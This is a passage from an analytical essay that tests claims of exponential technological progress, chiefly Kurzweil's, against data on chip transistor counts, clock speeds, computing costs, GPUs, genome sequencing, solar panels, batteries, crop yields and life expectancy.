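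The 2013 comparison included an example of this danger. A rule from work by Nordhaus made cost depend on both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final ranking. Time and the logarithm of production usually rise together, so a regression can give one a large effect and cancel it with an opposite effect from the other. The combination fits past data but forecasts badly as soon as the two stop rising together.

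### Early S-curves

An S-curve is the most difficult alternative to rule out, because its early part is almost exponential. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why better data may not help. They write growth as

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,H(y)\,y$$

where $k$ is the initial growth rate and $H$ is a brake that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. Early data reveal $k$ but very little about the brake. In one of their examples, $H$ stays at exactly 1 until $y$ reaches half the ceiling. Until then the curve is a perfect exponential, and even infinitely many exact measurements would not show whether the ceiling was 1 or 5.

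When people fit S-curves anyway, the results are biased towards a midpoint close to the present and a ceiling at about twice the current level. *Forecasting* (2020), a large survey of forecasting methods, reports that a fitted S-curve levels off as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. This seriously weakens Modis's 2002 conclusion that the rate of change was then at its peak, because an S-curve fitted to growth that was still accelerating could easily have produced the same midpoint.

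Knowing when growth starts to slow is not enough to determine an S-curve's ceiling. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, distinguishes symmetrical S-curves from others, such as the Gompertz curve, that start to slow further below their ceiling. If growth starts to slow when an index stands at 100, the ceiling is 200 on a symmetrical curve and about 272 on a Gompertz curve.

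Forecasters of "peak oil" have made the error repeatedly. Oil is finite and the production data are good, but they kept predicting an imminent global peak while production rose. Sandberg and colleagues recommend using knowledge from outside the data series, such as a physical limit. In a simulation with a true ceiling of 1, their average estimate improved from 0.88 to 1.04 when they knew the growth rate in advance, although single estimates remained much less certain than the average.

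### Looking inside the trend

In newer work on renewable energy, Baumgärtner and Farmer looked for limits to falling costs by splitting each technology's cost into parts. They found that the cost of solar panels and the other costs of building a solar plant had both fallen by about 12 percent a year since 1990. Wind turbines had become about 4 percent cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm had not fallen. A total cost that includes a fixed part cannot keep falling exponentially, even if it seems to at first.

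Suppose a product costs $100, of which $20 never changes and $80 falls by 10 percent a year. The total falls by 8 percent in the first year. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be $47 after nine years, while the true cost would be $51. After thirty years the forecast would be $8 and the true cost $23. Nine years of data on the total would barely show that its rate of decline was slowing, but separate data on the two parts would show almost immediately that one of them wasn't falling.

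Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power in 2050, they forecast about $8 with Moore's law and $12 to $15 with Wright's law, and they regard the choice between the laws as an open question. It may be settled soon, because at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Growth in their production has to slow before then, and once it does, the two laws will no longer predict the same costs.

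## Did computing hardware keep improving exponentially after 1999?

Computing hardware kept improving after 1999, but only some measures kept growing exponentially. The number of transistors on Intel's desktop processors doubled about every 23 months from 1999 to 2008. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, had been doubling just as fast but stopped rising around 2004. Computing power per dollar kept growing, but at roughly half its earlier rate after 2005 and even more slowly after 2015.

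| Measure | Pace while growth was fast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a desktop processor | Doubled every 23 months | Still exponential in 2008 |
| Speed of the top supercomputer | Doubled every 13 months | Still exponential in 2006 |
| Disk storage per dollar | Grew exponentially for about 30 years | Interrupted in 2011 |
| Capacity of a memory chip | Doubled every 18 months, then every 24 | Slowed in 1998 and again in 2006 |
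| Speed on a single task | Grew more than 50% a year | Slowed around 2004 |
| Processor throughput per dollar | Doubled every 14 months | Slowed around 2005 and again around 2015 |
| Clock speed | Doubled every 23 months | Stopped around 2004 |

### Transistor counts

Intel's *Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide* lists transistor counts for the processors the company launched up to 2008. The next table compares the counts for three of the desktop chips, in millions, with an exponential curve and a straight line, both drawn through the first and last chips.

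| Launch | Processor | Actual count | Exponential | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October 1999 | Pentium III | 28.1 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| 2 February 2004 | Pentium 4 | 125 | 131 | 360 |
| 17 November 2008 | Core i7 | 731 | 731 | 731 |

The last launch date comes from Intel (2008), a review of the company's year. From the first launch to the last is 108.8 months, and the count grew 26-fold, so the doubling time is

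$$\frac{108.8}{\log_2(731/28.1)} = \frac{108.8}{4.70} \approx 23 \text{ months}$$

The exponential curve and the straight line are both drawn through the two end points, so only the Pentium 4 can show which fits better. Its transistor count is about 4 percent below the exponential curve, while the straight line gives almost three times the actual count.

Choosing other chips changes the doubling time but not this conclusion. An earlier Pentium III, from February 1999, had only 9.5 million transistors because its cache (fast memory for data the processor needs often) was on separate chips. The October version had 256 kilobytes of cache on the processor itself, according to Intel (1999). Starting in February instead of October cuts the doubling time to 19 months. With the October start, ending with a server chip from September 2008, which had 1.9 billion transistors, cuts it to 18 months, and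 ending with a two-core desktop chip from January 2008 raises it to about 26 months. All of these doubling times are much shorter than the 54 months Tuomi found for Intel's chips of the late 1990s.

Most of the growth came from making transistors smaller. Intel's nominal line width shrank from 180 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in 1999 to 45 in 2008. Lines a quarter as wide fit 16 times as many transistors in the same area. Larger chips and tighter layouts account for the remaining factor of 1.6. The industry road map that Brenner cited in 2001 had projected 24-fold growth by 2009, so Intel was slightly ahead of schedule.

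Transistor counts in Intel's desktop chips grew more slowly after that. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* puts the 2014 Core i7-4790K at about 1.4 billion transistors, less than twice as many as the 2008 Core i7. The slowdown may partly reflect what Intel chose to sell, since its server chips had already passed 1.4 billion transistors in 2006.

### Why clock speed stopped

A processor works in time with a clock signal. Intel's first Pentium ran at 66 megahertz (66 million ticks a second) in March 1993, and the Pentium 4 of February 2004 ran at 3.4 gigahertz (3.4 billion). Clock speed rose 52-fold in just under eleven years, doubling every 23 months on average. The pace was almost identical before and after October 1999. The trend ended soon after February 2004, so extrapolating from more than a decade of steady exponential growth would have given the wrong forecast.

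If clock speeds had kept rising at the same pace, the Core i7 would have run at about 19 gigahertz in November 2008. Its fastest version ran at 3.2 gigahertz, slightly slower than the Pentium 4 of 2004. No processor on Intel's list, which ends in 2008, runs faster than 3.8 gigahertz, a speed the Pentium 4 reached by early 2005. The 2014 chip that Semiconductor Engineering describes reaches 4.4 gigahertz at most, a gain of 16 percent in about a decade.

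The cause was heat. A chip uses energy mainly when its transistors switch, and all of that energy turns into heat. The heat per unit of area is roughly proportional to

$$n\,C\,V^2 f$$

Here $n$ is the number of transistors per unit of area, $C$ is the capacitance of each transistor and its wires (the charge needed to raise their voltage by one volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the clock speed.

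In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage together. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains their rule with a typical shrink, in which every length becomes 1.4 times smaller. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, so $n$ doubles. Capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of 1.4, and the transistors switch 1.4 times faster, so the clock can speed up by the same factor. Multiplying these changes gives

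$$1.4^2\times\frac{1}{1.4}\times\frac{1}{1.4^2}\times 1.4 = 1$$

The chip therefore has twice as many transistors and a faster clock but gives off no more heat. This rule, called Dennard scaling, is why chips could become denser and faster at the same time for so long.

In practice, chips did get hotter. Horowitz (2014) attributes this to voltages falling more slowly than the rule required and designers raising clock speeds faster than it allowed. Intel's figures show both. Its fastest laptop processor of October 1999 ran at 1.6 volts. Line widths halved between 1999 and 2004, so the voltage should have halved too, to 0.8 volts, but Intel's laptop Pentium 4 of 2004 still needed 1.4 volts at full speed. Because energy depends on the square of the voltage, each switch used about three times as much energy as the rule would have allowed.

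Halving the line width should also have doubled the clock speed, from 733 megahertz to about 1.5 gigahertz, but Intel's chips reached 3.4 gigahertz. Much of the extra speed came from pipelining, which splits the work on each instruction into stages, as on an assembly line. Shorter stages allow a faster clock, but a faster clock makes the transistors switch more often and produce more heat.

Air cooling can remove about 130 watts from a processor, according to the National Research Council, and a fast Pentium 4 already used 115. Lowering the voltage further might have helped, but engineers had difficulty going below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked a lot of current once it was less than seven atoms thick (Shape of Code, *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, 2026).

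With the voltage fixed, the same shrink doubles the heat per unit of area if the clock speed rises by a factor of 1.4. If the clock speed stays constant, the heat per unit of area still rises by a factor of 1.4. Holding the clock speed constant therefore only slows the increase in heat, and a chip that keeps gaining transistors eventually has to leave some of them idle.

Coyle and Hampton date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004, while Shape of Code dates it to 2007, when chipmakers switched to a new insulating material. Intel's clock speeds fit the earlier date better.

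### Kurzweil's clock speed chart

*The Singularity Is Near* charts microprocessor clock speed rising exponentially until 2016. According to Kurzweil's source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, the figures from 2001 onwards came from the 2002 update of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the semiconductor industry's projection.

The 2001 edition of the road map projected clock speeds well above what Intel later reached. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, lists projected speeds of 1.7 gigahertz for 2001, 4.0 for 2004 and 6.7 for 2007. Intel was close to schedule in 2004, but the fastest new chip on its list for 2007 ran at 3.4 gigahertz, half the projected speed. The long-term table in Kahng's slides projects 11.5 gigahertz for 2010, 19.3 for 2013 and 28.8 for 2016. Intel's 4.4-gigahertz chip of 2014 ran at less than a quarter of the speed projected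 for 2013.

The road map assumed that clock speed would double every three years until 2007 and about every four years after that, much more slowly than in the decade before. Although the engineers who made the chips wrote the forecast and allowed for this slowdown, it was badly wrong within six years.

Kurzweil knew that the trend in clock speed had broken down in 2004, as Muehlhauser and Rieber point out, and he usually preferred to argue from price-performance. That is fair, because few people care about a processor's clock speed if it does the work they want. But the chart shows that it is risky to assume a trend will continue just because it is an exponential trend in information technology.

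### One task at a time

Clock speed is only one of three things that determine how long a program takes on a single processor core:

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{number of instructions}}{\text{instructions per tick}\times\text{ticks per second}}$$

A processor can become faster at a constant clock speed if it completes more instructions per tick. Horowitz reports that transistor circuits became about 100 times faster between the mid-1980s and 2014, while the speed of programs on a single processor rose more than 3,000-fold. The remaining factor of 30 or so came largely from better processor designs.

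The National Research Council found that single-processor speed on a standard set of test programs grew by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004, and more slowly afterwards. Manufacturers' plans gave no reason to expect growth to recover quickly. Designers had also used up many of the easier ways to do more per clock cycle. According to the council, some advanced processors could in theory complete at most four to six instructions per cycle, but many real programs averaged only slightly more than one.

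Manufacturers responded by putting several processor cores on each chip. Intel launched the two-core Pentium D in May 2005 and sold four-core desktop chips by 2007. Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core for the same heat, but only if the software can divide the work between them.

Suppose a fraction $p$ of a program has to run one step after another, while the rest divides perfectly among $n$ cores. The program then runs faster than on one core by a factor of

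$$\frac{1}{p+(1-p)/n}$$

This formula is called Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the program can't be divided, four cores make it about three times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. If the number of cores doubles at regular intervals, the program's speed follows an S-curve, so the user can see speed level off while the number of cores is still growing exponentially.

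### Supercomputers

This problem affects supercomputers less because their users choose, or write, programs that divide well among many processors. Nordhaus used the TOP500 list, which ranks the world's fastest machines on a common test. The fastest machine performed 59.7 billion calculations a second in June 1993 and 280,600 billion in November 2006, a growth rate of 87 percent a year, or a doubling about every 13 months.

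That is faster than the growth in Nordhaus's sample of smaller computers, and the end of Dennard scaling had not visibly slowed the growth by 2006. But part of the growth came from adding processors, so the record is weak evidence of how much computing power a fixed sum could buy.

### Memory, disks and energy

Memory slowed at a different time from processors. If memory chip capacity had kept growing at the pace it held until 1998, it would have increased 64-fold between 1999 and 2008. At the slower rates described earlier, it grew only about 16-fold.

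Muehlhauser and Rieber also found that the amount of main memory (DRAM) a dollar bought grew almost exactly exponentially for many years, then more slowly. The price of SRAM, the faster memory used in processor caches, fell very quickly in the 1980s but more slowly from 1990 onwards, so its slowdown was well under way when Kurzweil published his 1999 book.

Disk storage per dollar grew exponentially from 1999 until the Thai floods of 2011. Some companies had priced their online services on the assumption that disks would keep getting cheaper at the same rate, and they struggled to keep those prices after the floods. Unlike the slowdown in clock speed, this interruption was caused by a disaster rather than a physical limit. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data end too early to show whether the old growth rate returned.

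The best-known long series on computers' energy efficiency, compiled by Jonathan Koomey, shows computations per kilowatt-hour doubling about every 19 months from 1946 to 2009. This six-decade average cannot show what happened in the last few years of the series, but the physics of transistors gives a reason to expect a slowdown.

Under Dennard's rule, each generation of chips cuts the energy per switch by a factor of $1.4^3$, or about 2.7. With a new generation every two years, which was roughly Intel's pace, the energy halves every 16 months. If the voltage stays the same, only the capacitance falls, so the energy drops by a factor of 1.4 per generation and takes about four years to halve. Shape of Code finds that switching energy fell more slowly once the decline in voltages slowed.

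Energy efficiency still improved, as two desktop chips show. The 2004 Pentium 4 that Semiconductor Engineering uses for comparison had 125 million transistors and a power rating of 115 watts, while the 2014 Core i7 had about 1.4 billion transistors and a rating of 88 watts. Transistors per watt rose about 15-fold, doubling roughly every two and a half years. This is a crude measure of efficiency because it ignores how often the transistors switch and how much useful work they do.

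### Nordhaus's two centuries of computing

Kurzweil based most of his case on price-performance, and Nordhaus's 2007 study has the longest record of it. Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a unit of computing power fell by a factor of about seven trillion between the era of hand calculation and 2006. Nearly all of this improvement came after 1945. He found that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk.

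Nordhaus reported logarithmic growth rates, which are much smaller than the equivalent annual percentages when growth is fast. The table shows his estimates converted to ordinary annual growth in computing power per dollar.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 23 months |
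| 1975–1985 | 24% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 14 months |

Kurzweil was nearly right about the pace around 2001, when he wrote that computing power per dollar was doubling every year. The table gives less support to his claim that the doubling time had been shrinking steadily. It lengthened for three decades after 1955, dropped sharply around 1985 and then rose slightly. Nordhaus could not explain the slow years, and the slight slowdown after 1995 is too small to be statistically significant. (The tests described earlier for growth faster than exponential used much of the same kind of long-run data.)

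AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) summarizes another estimate, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008 using a different collection of computer prices. They found that the number of instructions per second that a dollar bought had grown tenfold every 5.6 years over the long run, or 51 percent a year, and tenfold every 3.5 years recently. But calculations with decimals, on a test widely used for scientific computers, had grown tenfold only every 7.7 years, or 35 percent a year. Both are clearly exponential, but over 30 years, 51 percent a year gives growth of about 230,000-fold and 35 percent gives about 8,000-fold.

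Readers in 2008 therefore had good evidence of rapid exponential growth, but it was less independent than it seemed. AI Impacts notes that several well-known series, including Nordhaus's, rely heavily on data that Hans Moravec collected. The series agree partly because they share this source.

### Did the cost of computing slow in 2005 or 2015?

Coyle and Hampton extended this work to 2022, using benchmark scores and launch prices for processors. They wrote that the fall in the cost of computation had slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier". Their estimates are more complicated than that. The table gives the yearly fall in the cost of computation, converted from their logarithms into percentages.

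| Period | Many tasks at once | One task at a time | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 44% | 22% | 36% |
| 2005–2015 | 22% | 13% | 19% |
| 2015–2022 | 11% | 5% | 3% |

The first two columns are for whole-number calculations. The average also includes two tests of calculations with decimals.

The cost of running many tasks at once halved every 14 months up to 2005, very close to Nordhaus's estimate for the same years. The halving time then rose to 33 months between 2005 and 2015, and to nearly six years after that. The slowdown after 2005 is statistically significant on three of the four tests, so Coyle and Hampton's own cost figures don't fit the claim that nothing slowed before the mid-2010s. Their performance figures fit it better, because throughput kept growing at its earlier pace until about 2015. If throughput grew as fast as before but its cost fell more slowly,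 buyers must have been paying relatively more for each processor.

Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 as the break points in advance, partly to divide the period evenly, so their method cannot show exactly when the changes happened. The average for 2015 to 2022 also depends heavily on one test, in which the cost of running a single program that calculates with decimals rose by about 15 percent a year. They suggest that demand for such computing from AI and other heavy users, and chip shortages during the pandemic, may have contributed to this increase.

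We can use these figures to check what Kurzweil's versions of the trend implied for 1999 to 2008. The results are approximate because the rates below come from periods that overlap those nine years but don't match them exactly.

| Basis | Growth in computing per dollar over nine years |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil, doubling every year | 512-fold |
| Kurzweil's fitted formula | 220-fold |
| Kurzweil, doubling every 18 months | 64-fold |
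| Nordhaus's rate for 1995–2006 | 240-fold |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber's rate for 2000–2014 | 180-fold |
| Coyle and Hampton, many tasks at once | 70-fold |
| Coyle and Hampton, one task at a time | 7- to 15-fold |

Kurzweil's fitted formula agreed well with the two measures that rely most on simple operations per second. It was about three times too high for processors doing many tasks, and at least fifteen times too high for processors doing a single task. Nordhaus's rate probably overstates growth in the last few years of the period, because his data end in 2006, soon after clock speeds stalled. Muehlhauser and Rieber concluded in 2014 that computing per dollar was still growing exponentially, but AI Impacts noticed that growth in their data seemed to drop sharply in the last few years.

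### Parallel chips and what a dollar buys

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images for video games, but from about 2010 researchers increasingly used them for machine learning, which requires huge numbers of similar multiplications and additions. Google later built a more specialized chip for these calculations, the tensor processing unit, and has let outside customers use it since 2018.

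Coyle and Hampton estimated that the cost of GPU computation fell by 28 percent a year from 2006 to 2015, halving about every two years, and by 17 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, halving about every 3.7 years. Over those 16 years it fell about 70-fold, while the average cost of computation on ordinary processors fell about eightfold.

This comparison probably favours GPUs, because their figures are theoretical peak speeds, while those for ordinary processors come from running real programs. The National Research Council criticised peak rates, writing that one "gives a computer's speed when it is doing nothing". Even so, both series slowed after 2015, and switching from ordinary processors to GPUs did not restore the growth rate of the early 2000s.

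AI Impacts found a similar pace with another method. Between about 2011 and 2017, price-performance for the cheapest hardware grew at a rate that would increase it tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or double it every three to five years. This is much slower than "Huang's law", the popular claim that GPU performance doubles about every 13 months. Huang's law implies a gain of about 90-fold over seven years, but the cost of GPU computation fell less than fourfold between 2015 and 2022. Huang's law doesn't account for price, so a manufacturer could satisfy it with faster chips that also cost much more.

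Buyers can also rent computing power by the hour from cloud companies. Coyle and Hampton found that Amazon's prices for this service in Britain, adjusted for performance, fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market, and more slowly since the mid-2010s. Part of that fall came from competition, because chips did not change that suddenly at the end of 2013.

To estimate the overall cost of computing, Coyle and Hampton had to guess how much of it people did on GPUs. If the share reached only 5 percent by 2022, the overall cost fell by about 4 percent a year after 2015. If it reached half, the cost fell by about 17 percent a year, almost as fast as in the previous decade. The series ends in 2022, before the newest AI chips. How much a buyer benefits also depends on the type of work. A company that trains AI models can do most of its work on parallel chips and benefit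 from the faster decline, while someone running one long calculation that can't be split up got very little extra computing for each dollar after 2015.

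## How fast did technologies outside computing improve?

Outside computing, most technologies with good records improved by about 2 to 13 percent a year, compared with 19 to 37 percent for storing, sending and processing information. Crop yields and record life expectancy grew roughly linearly, and the fastest airliner in service today is slower than the fastest in 1999. Genome sequencing is the main exception. Its cost fell much faster than the cost of computing for four years from late 2007.

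### Energy compared with information

In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) took the three functions from their earlier work on information and applied them to energy. A battery stores energy, a power line transports it and an engine transforms it. Most of their records start in the 1880s or 1890s and end between 2002 and 2005.

| Function | Information, growth per year | Energy, growth per year |
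|---|---|---|
| Storing | 21–26% | 3–4% |
| Transporting | 19% | 4–13% |
| Transforming | 31–37% | 5–6% |

An exponential fitted all eight energy measures better than a straight line did. For power lines, measured in watts times distance, the exponential accounted for 93 percent of the variation and the line for 18 percent. For engine power per dollar, the figures were much closer, at 74 percent for the exponential and 64 percent for the line. Koh and Magee warned that such percentages are hard to compare between two different kinds of equation, but the logarithmic charts also supported the exponential.

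Engine power per dollar grew by an average of 6.4 percent a year from 1896 to 2002, the second-highest rate of the eight, but it hardly improved during the last 60 years of that period. Koh and Magee suggest that engines had to meet new requirements for fuel economy, noise and emissions. Meeting them cost money, but power per dollar doesn't measure those improvements.

### Surveys of costs and patents

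Among the 66 technologies whose costs Farmer and Lafond collected, the median cost fell by about 6 percent a year. At that rate, a cost takes more than eleven years to halve. Transistors, memory chips, hard drives and laser diodes became 30 to 44 percent cheaper each year, and DNA sequencing 57 percent. None of the others, led by polyester fibre, became cheaper by more than about 11 percent a year. After inflation, coal cost about as much as it had in 1890, and the cost of American nuclear electricity had roughly doubled or tripled.

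More than half the sample is chemicals, and most of their records stop around 1972, so the median is weak evidence about 1999 to 2008. It probably also understates progress in consumer goods, because Farmer and Lafond did not adjust for improvements in quality, such as better television pictures.

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to cover almost all patented technologies. They took 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to 2015, which examiners had classified under both an American and an international system. They counted the overlap between a class in one system and a class in the other as a technology if it contained at least 100 patents, which gave them 1,757 technologies.

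Nobody has performance records for most of these, so Singh and colleagues estimated the rates from citations. They started with 30 technologies whose rates researchers had measured. The faster ones tended to have more "central" patents, meaning patents that lie on many of the citation paths between earlier and later inventions. If $X$ is the average centrality of a technology's patents, on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated rate is proportional to

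$$e^{6.22X}$$

An increase of 0.1 in centrality therefore multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.9.

The average estimate was 19 percent a year, but a minority of very fast-improving technologies raises that average. More than 60 percent of the technologies improved by less than 12.5 percent a year, and only 201 improved faster than the 36.5 percent that Singh and colleagues give for computer chips. Mechanical hair removal improved the slowest, at 1.9 percent, and candles improved by 2.8 percent. The 20 fastest all involved software, and the fastest of these was the management of computer networks, at 229 percent.

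The highest figures deserve little trust, because the formula magnifies small errors in centrality and few people have measured progress in software directly. The survey also can't show whether progress has been exponential or linear, because its method assumes that every technology improves exponentially and estimates only how fast.

One of its results does bear on Kurzweil's theory that growing investment speeds up progress. The number of patents in a technology, a rough proxy for research effort, accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in improvement rates between technologies. More effort may still speed up a given technology, but it doesn't seem to explain why chips improve faster than candles.

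### Sequencing a human genome

NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, has tracked sequencing costs since 2001 at the centres it funds. The halving times below come from the figures that Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand reproduce in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*.

| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
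| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $525 | 33 months |

The cost of sequencing a genome began to fall much faster when the centres switched to second-generation machines, which read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. By October 2008 a genome cost $342,502, about a twentieth of the price a year earlier.

Extending the 2001–2007 trend would have produced a forecast cost of about $1.3 million for October 2011, which is 170 times too high. Extending the 2007–2011 trend would have produced a forecast of a hundredth of a cent for May 2022, which is far too low.

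The task also became somewhat easier, because NHGRI's cost figures since January 2008 are for "re-sequencing", in which researchers piece together a new genome using an existing one as a guide. The figures also leave out most of the analysis that follows. These choices affect the exact numbers, but they can't plausibly explain a 900-fold fall in cost in four years.

In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026), which makes sequencing machines, announced a price of $60 per genome. At that price, the cost of sequencing a genome would have halved about every 17 months since May 2022, but a supplier's price may not include all the labour and equipment that NHGRI counts.

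### Solar panels and batteries

Solar panels cost $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, in 2019 dollars, according to Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*. That is a fall of about 12 percent a year, but progress was slower from 1999 to 2008. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the price of a complete solar installation in the United States fell from $10.80 per watt in 1998 to $7.50 in 2008, or 3.6 percent a year. Nagy and colleagues noted that solar costs had risen shortly before 2009, partly because materials had become more expensive. Experts at the time correctly expected this to be a brief departure from the trend.

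Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The same trend implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports an average of 4.4 cents for that year, slightly more than in 2024. This figure is for large solar plants, which produce cheaper electricity than home systems, so progress has probably been a little slower than the forecast. The research firm BloombergNEF expects solar costs to fall by another 30 percent by 2035, or only about 3.5 percent a year, according to Semafor's *Battery storage prices drop to record low, report finds* (2026).

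Battery prices have fallen much faster since 2010 than the record up to 2005 suggested they would. Koh and Magee found that the energy a dollar's worth of battery could store grew by only 3.1 percent a year between 1950 and 2005. Lead-acid batteries, a nineteenth-century invention, were still the cheapest, and nothing in the data suggested that lithium-ion batteries would overtake them. The German news report *Bloomberg-Studie* (2025) says the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from nearly $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. That is almost 14 percent a year.

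Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik later estimated that the price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 13 percent a year from 1992 to 2016. Koh and Magee fitted their trends to the best value available at each date, so a technology that was still expensive but improving fast had no effect on the result. Their method is useful for describing past progress, but it can miss a technology that is about to become the best available.

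The battery price rose by 5 percent to $117 in 2026, only the second increase since 2010. BloombergNEF had forecast that it would keep falling, to $105. Kothari (2026), in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the rise to tariffs and to rapidly growing demand for batteries that store electricity for the grid.

### Maize, life expectancy and airliners

American farmers harvested about 42 bushels of maize per acre in 1955 and 179 in 2024. A straight line through those two points gives 111 bushels at the midpoint, and an exponential curve gives 87. Actual yields averaged about 116 over the ten years around the midpoint, much closer to the straight line. Yields rose by about 2.2 bushels a year from 1999 (134 bushels) to 2008 (153), and by about 1.6 a year from 2008 to 2024, though single years depend heavily on the weather. In 2013 Patricio Grassini and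 colleagues reported that straight lines also fit the yields of other major cereals well, except where yields have levelled off, as with rice in eastern Asia and wheat in north-western Europe.

Life expectancy rose linearly for even longer. In 2002 Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by almost three months a year since 1840. Japan held the record at the time, and life expectancy for women there rose from 84.0 years in 1999 to 86.1 in 2008, nearly the old pace. It then rose by less than a month a year, to 87.1 in 2024. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that gains had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest.

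Linear gains in life expectancy can come from exponential progress in medicine. An adult's yearly risk of death roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so at age $x$ it is about

$$A\cdot 2^{x/8}$$

where $A$ sets the overall level of risk. Halving $A$ gives a 70-year-old the risk that a 62-year-old had before, and so adds about eight years to life. If death rates halved every 33 years, life expectancy would rise by about a quarter of a year each year, close to the historical pace. (Much of the early gain came from saving children, which this formula doesn't cover.) The same history can therefore be exponential in death rates and linear in years of life.

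Passenger speed is the clearest case of a trend that stopped. Jet airliners reached about 900 kilometres an hour around 1960. Concorde was still crossing the Atlantic at about 2,200 in 1999, but its operators retired it in 2003, and the top speed has been roughly 900 since then. Road travel did become safer. Deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States fell from 1.55 in 1999 to 1.26 in 2008, but that improvement has since slowed too, with the rate at about 1.2 in 2024.

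### Why the rates differ

Engineers can shrink a transistor and it still does its job, often better, but they can't shrink a passenger or a field of maize in the same way. A solar panel has to cover enough ground to catch the sunlight, and one that converts 20 percent of that light into electricity can become at most five times as efficient. According to Koh and Magee, steam turbines went from less than 1 percent efficiency in 1700 to about 40 percent in 2000, so less than a factor of 2.5 remains. Information has no comparable limit nearby, because a message can in principle arrive without loss.

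Koh and Magee also argue that information technology divides more easily into separate parts than energy technology, so engineers can improve one part without redesigning the rest. They argue that energy technology's greater age does not by itself explain its slower progress, because their records for information technology also go back to the nineteenth century and show faster progress over the whole period.

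Solar panels and batteries cannot shrink like transistors, but factories make them in huge numbers. That gives manufacturers many chances to cut costs, as Wright's law would predict. Nuclear plants are large and few, and their builders have had to meet stricter safety rules. Farmer and Lafond point out that making electricity safer and cleaner costs money, so some of the apparent failure in a price series reflects improvements in safety and cleanliness that prices don't measure.

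Progress can also stop because nobody wants to pay for more of it. The Kurzweil Library's *Thinking quantitatively about technological progress* (2011) gives the example of railways. Once they reach every city, another line is of little use, so the industry has less reason to build and improve. Concorde had several of these problems. Drag made it burn several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, US rules banned supersonic passenger flights over land because of the noise, and few people would pay the fare.

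### Do fields speed up when they become information technologies?

Kurzweil's answer to cases like these was that a field begins to improve exponentially once it becomes an information technology. He was making two claims. The first is that information technologies improve faster than others, and the evidence for it is good. Of the 174 technologies that Singh and colleagues could place in an existing category for computers and communications, 106 (61 percent) had estimated improvement rates above that of computer chips, compared with about 6 percent of the technologies in all the other categories. Other economists had drawn up the categories in 2001, so nobody designed them to produce this result.

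The other claim, that a field speeds up when it *becomes* an information technology, is much harder to support. Sequencing already produced digital data in 2001, but the sharp acceleration came more than six years later, with new machines. Improvement then slowed in 2011, although sequencing was still digital. Kurzweil also counted solar panels as an information technology, but in Farmer and Lafond's data they became cheaper about as fast as polyester fibre, which is not one.

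Medicine fits Kurzweil's argument less well. He has often said that medicine became an information technology when scientists finished sequencing the human genome in 2003. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though many of the tools of drug research had become vastly cheaper. The number has recovered somewhat since about 2010, but far more slowly than computing has improved.

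Researchers could fairly test whether fields improve faster once they become information technologies if they set the criteria before looking at the results. They would need a rule for when a field counts as an information technology, such as the share of its research budget spent on computing. They would then list every field that meets the rule, including the disappointing ones, and choose a measure of performance for each. Finally, they would compare growth before and after each field met the rule with growth in similar fields that had not met it. None of the three surveys did this. Kurzweil's forecasts from around 2001 are a limited substitute, because he named the fields in advance. Progress in sequencing then sped up, progress in memory chips slowed down, and life expectancy never came close to the annual gain of more than a year that he had predicted.

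## Does productivity in the whole economy grow exponentially or linearly?

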